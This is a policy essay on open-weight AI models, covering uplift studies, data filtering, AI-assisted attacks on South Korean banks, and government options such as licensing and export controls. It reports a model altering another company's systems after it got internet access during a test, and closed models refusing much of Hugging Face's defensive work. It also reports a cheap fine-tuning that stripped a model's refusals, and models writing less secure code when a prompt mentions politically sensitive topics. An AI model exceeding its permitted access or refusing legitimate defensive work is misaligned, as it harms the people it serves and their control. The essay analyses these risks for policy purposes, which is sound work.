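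The two studies that Kapoor and colleagues cite made the right comparison, between people who had a language model and people who had only the internet. They found no significant difference in access to the information needed for an attack. But both date from early 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Those test results are weak evidence of danger, but they mean the 2024 findings are no longer very reassuring.

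OpenAI ran the most direct test of what publishing a particular model would add to harm. Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, because others might do the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, the altered gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art.

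This design addresses a weakness in most pre-release tests, which examine a model as its developer made it rather than as an attacker might change it. It also uses two useful baselines. But OpenAI chose the risk threshold and did the testing itself, and it had an interest in a favourable result because it wanted to release the model. The researchers could also measure only the most dangerous version they managed to produce, and better training methods might later produce a more dangerous one from the same weights.

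The cybersecurity result is also out of date. It supports the decision to publish gpt-oss in August 2025, when the alternatives were much weaker than they are now, but it doesn't show how dangerous a model like GLM-5.3 is. For biology, the most relevant comparison for current models would be a controlled study that gives some people a recent open-weight model, others a closed model with its safeguards on, and the rest only the internet. Researchers could measure performance on harmless laboratory work that requires skills similar to those needed for harmful work.

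### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can try to stop a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data with text related to biological threats filtered out, and comparing them with similar models trained on unfiltered text.

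The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, making it more than ten times as durable as the safeguards added after training that they tested against it. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing used in training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. That is a serious limitation for models that can search the web or read documents. Filtering would slow down someone who didn't know what to look for, but it would do less to stop someone who already had the right papers and wanted help understanding them.

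It is also unclear how well data filtering works on larger models. GLM-5.3's base model has about 100 times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing material from ordinary biology. Developers have begun to filter data for larger models anyway. OpenAI says it removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss.

Other tests have been less encouraging. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. This cut the margin by which the model beat random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, but about two-thirds of that margin remained. The filtering had little effect on useful abilities.

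*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined models that learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. It found that further training could quickly restore some of the knowledge that developers had tried to exclude. So although filtering worked for a language model in *Deep Ignorance*, it may not work for specialised biological models, which may matter more to a skilled attacker.

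Filtering is probably less suited to cybersecurity. A developer can leave out a narrow area of virology without making a model much less helpful to most people. But finding and repairing software flaws requires much of the knowledge an attacker needs, so removing that knowledge would also make a model worse at ordinary programming.

### Would a closed model have served as well?

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean banks and other financial companies. The attacks exposed personal data on at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, including about 25,000 customers of Shinhan Bank (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits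 fall after cyberattacks*). Some of that money might have moved anyway, but the breaches clearly harmed more than the banks' reputations.

A US House Committee on Homeland Security report calls the cyberattacks on Korean banks an early warning about Chinese open-weight models and says that a DeepSeek model powered the attacker's main tool. The committee is a political source, and its report argues for building an American alternative to these models. Details from the security company CrowdStrike complicate this account, because the attacker also used a closed model. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, writes that the attacker used ARTEX, an automated security-testing tool developed in China, with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6.

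The attacker ran the models in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that Claude itself helped with the breaches. That may be true, but the sessions alone don't prove it, because people can also connect Claude Code to other companies' models.

The attacker evidently had access to at least one capable closed model, and might have been able to carry out the attacks without an open-weight one. The published accounts don't establish how much each model contributed, or whether the attacker ran the DeepSeek and GLM models privately or used them through an online service. If the attacker used a service, DeepSeek and Z.ai could have offered the same access without publishing the weights. The breaches are strong evidence that AI helps criminals attack real institutions, but they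 only weakly suggest that published weights made the difference.

CrowdStrike's findings complicate an argument that Lambert made on 6 October. According to Blanco, Lambert thought the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October, as The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports. A month without a known attack was not very strong evidence of safety anyway, since investigators need time to work out which tools an attacker used, and often can't.

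The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a broader warning on 24 November. It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

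Some of these attackers evidently didn't need open-weight models, because resold access worked well enough. For others, published weights may have lowered the cost and removed the risk that a provider would close their account. Lower costs can greatly increase harm even when the methods are old, because the same person can attack many more targets. To measure that effect, the agency would need to compare attacks that used open models with those that used resold access, including how many targets each reached and how often providers interrupted them.

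Hugging Face's experience is the clearest example of a benefit to defenders. The Next Web reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Brookings recounts that closed models were more capable at the time but refused much of the work. A closed model could have done the job if its provider had switched off the relevant safeguards for Hugging Face in advance. Otherwise, the company would have had to ask for permission during the attack. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it didn't refuse, and it is useful to attackers for the same reason.

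Hugging Face has a commercial interest in telling this story. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face also has specialists who can run a model with 700 billion parameters, while most hospitals would have to rely on a security company to run one for them.

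## What governments can do about published weights

A government cannot recall a model's weights once people have copied them, but it can make them harder to find, stop large companies from running them, or refuse to buy products built on them. It can also act before the developer publishes the weights.

| Where a government acts | Typical measure | What it can reach once copies exist |
|---|---|---|
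| Before release | Compulsory tests, or a licence to publish | Only the developer's later models |
| Hosting sites | Orders to remove files | New downloads from those sites |
| Companies that run models | Duties on cloud and AI services | Large-scale use in that country |
| Public purchasing | Bans or conditions in contracts | Government agencies and their suppliers |
| Chips | Export licences | The training of later models, and the running of very large ones |

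*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on. A ban would have to combine several of these measures, and some copies would escape all of them.

### Testing and licensing before release

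Only a rule that applies before release can keep a dangerous model's weights off the internet altogether. The European Union has such rules for models with systemic risk, and its open-source exemption doesn't cover those models. The United States began a voluntary review of the most capable new models in summer 2026. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review exempts open-weight models made by American companies. The White House had no plans to publish the rules. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the government has since refused, in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, to release a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Outsiders therefore can't check exactly what the review covers.

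In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes banning open models as a class but thinks exempting them from the review is a mistake. During a cybersecurity test, a testing company's error gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. If that version had the same fault, Meta couldn't withdraw it after publication, so the plan is a reason for more testing.

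Testers should examine an open model in the state an attacker would use, with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. This answers the objection that tests of open models are pointless because users can strip out the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy's answer, that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning, is true but weaker, because a closed model's developer can shut down the accounts of people who try. Removing the safeguards for a test needn't be expensive. According to Bot Mutiny, a November 2026 House report says that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

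Compulsory tests would do little unless a government could forbid publication when a model failed. In the United States, such a ban might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. One argument for protection is that researchers publish weights, much as they publish results, for others to study and build on. But hardly anyone reads weights, and most people who download them want to run a program.

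American courts are especially wary of laws that require permission to publish. A licensing law would therefore be safer from legal challenge with narrow criteria, a short deadline for decisions and quick access to a judge. The deadline would also limit how much testers could do. Rules about which models a bank may use, or which products an agency may buy, raise fewer free-speech problems because anyone could still publish and study the weights.

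Even if an American licensing law survived in court, it would have a large gap, because it wouldn't bind Z.ai or Moonshot when they publish weights from China.

### Hosting sites and the companies that run models

MacCarthy believes the United States could enforce a ban on models that fail their tests. Attackers would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run the model on servers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, expects a ban to stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because weights spread around the world within minutes.

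Peng is probably right about the files. If Hugging Face removed a model, the Chinese site ModelScope or anyone else with a copy could still offer it. MacCarthy points out that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people break the law. Copyright is the closer comparison because files are easy to copy. Enforcement has made piracy less convenient but hasn't ended it. A similar result for weights would help against harms that depend on many casual offenders, but would do little against a single determined group.

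MacCarthy's argument is stronger for the companies that run models, at least for the largest ones. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 65 gigabytes for 117 billion parameters. Stored at the same precision, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need:

2,800 ÷ 117 × 65 ≈ 1,560 gigabytes

A model with about 1,600 gigabytes of weights would fill about 20 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running it would take additional memory. Few individuals own that many chips, so most would have to rent them or use someone else's service. But gpt-oss-120b fits on one such chip, and many smaller models run on a laptop. A government's ability to control who uses published weights therefore depends on how large a model has to be to do serious harm, and that size is likely to fall as training methods improve.

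Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. A company that sells answers from GLM-5.3 can see what its customers ask for, but one that only rents out chips usually doesn't know which model a customer is running. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's files or take the customer's word. Offshore hosts are even harder to reach, and MacCarthy accepts that dealing with them would take international cooperation.

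### Export controls

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or information abroad. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still work after developers have published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The American government has tried export controls on closed models and on chips.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. It concludes that the restriction was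 hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. Arguably the restriction also worked, since the government got its safeguards. But it had an immediate effect only because Anthropic controlled every copy of the models. The same letter to Z.ai about GLM-5.2 would not have disabled the copies on other people's machines.

An earlier rule, from January 2025, explicitly left open-weight models out. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes how the rule treated a closed model built on an open-weight one. The controls applied only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For a company building on Kimi K2.5, by Epoch AI's estimate of that model's training, the lower limit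 would have been:

(2.5 × 10²⁵) ÷ (5.8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 4.3 times the original training

The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than would be needed to match the best open-weight model. This was sensible, because there is little point in guarding a model's weights when anyone can download an equally good model. It also meant that each stronger open release, including a Chinese one, could exempt more American closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

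Applying export controls to open weights themselves would be much more disruptive. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access. Such controls would also do little about misuse within the country that imposed them.

Chips are physical objects, so governments can control them more easily than files. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains. Since 19 November, data centres have needed a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final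 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, except for some American-owned buyers.

These controls could delay the next Kimi or DeepSeek model and make it more expensive for Chinese companies to serve the current ones. They don't affect an American criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on chips in the United States. The delay may be modest, because Chinese developers have been catching up faster than you would expect from their computing power alone.

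### American policy since 2024

In 2024 the Commerce Department's NTIA completed a long study of whether developers should be free to publish weights. It set out three options, as Farahany recounts in the newsletter *Thinking Freely*, and advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict publication yet. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged American developers to publish open models, partly in the hope that the rest of the world would adopt them.

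By 2026, officials were worried mainly about Chinese open models and how their developers had made them. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". The same month a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would set up a process for deterring such theft, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Talk of restricting Chinese open models prompted the industry's open letter that month. Reports followed in August that the voluntary review left out open-weight models.

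In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. Bot Mutiny says the agencies thought Beijing probably knew about it. Reuters (November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique.

Punishing distillation might discourage developers from doing it again, but it wouldn't affect models they have already published. Even sanctions on a developer may have little effect on who uses its weights. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names, but this hasn't stopped Americans from downloading its model GLM-5.3.

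A bill before Congress takes a milder approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in early September that the bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Such a law could reduce demand for Chinese models without anyone having to trace copies, if businesses had a good American model to switch to. They may not have one at the moment. The House report says the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

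The Trump administration has also considered making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three people told Reuters the plan was a way to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In mid-November it wasn't clear whether the idea had much support, and officials had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over these models.

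### What the House chairmen found

On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Committee on Homeland Security, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Both are Republicans, and the report presents only their views, so it doesn't show what the Democrats on their committees think. Its press release was titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), which gives an idea of the report's tone.

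The factual findings are still useful, because they come partly from the companies' own documents and written answers:

| Company | What it does with Chinese models | What it told investigators, or what others found |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day | It uses servers in the United States and has paid no Chinese developer |
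| DoorDash | Has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families | Replacing one of them could take six months, but most other uses could move almost immediately |
| Anysphere | Built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model | The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model |

*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that DoorDash counted a model family only if it had spent at least $5,000 running it. Twenty-five families could meet that threshold with a total of only $125,000, so the count is stronger evidence that DoorDash's engineers had tried many models than that the company depends on them. Airbnb says its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", which could be true even with 80,000 exchanges a day on Qwen.

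The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid $5 billion to remove it. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison, because replacing most of its Chinese models would be much easier than removing radios from cell towers. But the House Committee on Homeland Security argues that models are harder to trace than equipment, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Anysphere's Composer 2 is a good example.

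The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The Select Committee's leaders from both parties had already proposed a bill in June 2025 to bar federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). A government can enforce a purchasing rule without controlling every copy of a model, because it can refuse to pay a supplier that breaks the contract, but it first has to know which models the supplier uses.

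### Why renamed derivatives defeat an inventory

One group of recommendations has the heading "Know What Is Running". Two of the report's proposals would serve that aim. The first is a provenance standard, meaning an agreed way to record where a model came from. The second is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other parts inside a product. To be reliable, an official inventory based on these would need:

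- the exact version of each model, with a digital fingerprint of its files
- every base model behind it, back to one that somebody trained from scratch
- any other model whose answers went into its training data
- who runs it, where and for what purpose
- an inspector with the right to check these entries

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. It would identify an exact copy of Qwen released under a new name, but even slight further training gives a derivative a different fingerprint. The inventory would then have to rely on what the derivative's maker declared, and makers often don't name the base model.

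The errors add up when a product has several suppliers. Suppose a bank buys a chatbot from a company that adapted another firm's model, which was itself a derivative of Qwen. If each of three suppliers in such a chain had an 80% chance of declaring its source correctly, the chance of a complete record would be:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

Although these figures are invented, the problem is real. Townsend (2026) describes research by the technology company Cisco in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, showing that a country-of-origin label can hide which models a model was derived from, and the behaviour and security risks it may have inherited from them.

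Comparing weights could expose many undeclared derivatives, but inspectors would need access to the weights. Composer 2 is proprietary, so an outsider can't download it and compare it with Moonshot's models. A licence that requires credit may not help either, because a company that offers a model only through its own service often doesn't have to pass the licence on to customers. Whoever compiles an inventory of open weights would therefore need a legal right to inspect closed products too.

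The government would also have to decide what makes a model Chinese. A rule based on the developer's country would ban DeepSeek's version of Llama from federal systems but might miss an American company's derivative of Qwen, the kind of model the chairmen are most concerned about. A rule based on where most of the training happened might allow DeepSeek's version of Llama.

Spending records are a poor substitute for an inventory because, as IANS notes, they reveal little about how widely companies use models they can download without paying the developer.

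### Objections to the House report

In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (Global Times, 2026), Chinese industry experts say the inquiry was politically driven and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in the outcome, but American businesses also worry about losing access to open-weight models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve that access, saying the models benefit companies across industries, for example by lowering costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

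A more serious weakness is that the House report combines two problems that need different remedies. Legitimate companies may come to depend on Chinese developers, and attackers can use published weights without supervision. A bill of materials listing the models used at Airbnb and DoorDash might help with the first problem but not the second, because criminals won't disclose which models they use.

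The chairmen accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, but doing so doesn't fix faults in the model itself. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Programmers would need to know about that wherever the model ran, so the recommendation to evaluate Chinese models systematically is easier to defend than a general warning about their origin. The government could apply the same tests to American open models, which may have faults of their own.

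Restrictions on American developers could increase dependence on China. Another article in Just Security supports Hedlin's argument that Chinese models would spread even if American developers stopped publishing theirs. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, also warns that America's strategy of focusing on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

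### China's policy

The Chinese government supports open release. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the State Council, China's cabinet, has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee says that leading developers make heavy losses and stay in business with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. It also quotes researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". That phrase is evidence that some people near the government think about dependence in these terms, but it isn't a statement of policy.

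China also has domestic reasons to want models that companies can adapt. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that China's idea of general AI emphasises practical goals, such as higher manufacturing productivity, and models tailored to particular industries. Open weights suit that plan because a factory can adapt a model to its own machines. Beijing might therefore support open release even if nobody abroad downloaded Chinese models.

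That support may not last. The House report says that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did so, companies such as Airbnb would have only the versions they had already downloaded. The restrictions would also keep the most capable new weights from attackers outside China, which American officials have no direct way to do.

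MacCarthy hopes Chinese developers will accept testing if it is a condition of access to the American market. Losing that access would matter little to a developer whose American users pay it nothing, but it would matter more if Chinese companies started charging for licences. MacCarthy also thinks the American and Chinese governments could agree on narrow, technical controls against cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, because they already cooperate against online scam centres and child abuse networks. Such an agreement would have to cover models before their release.
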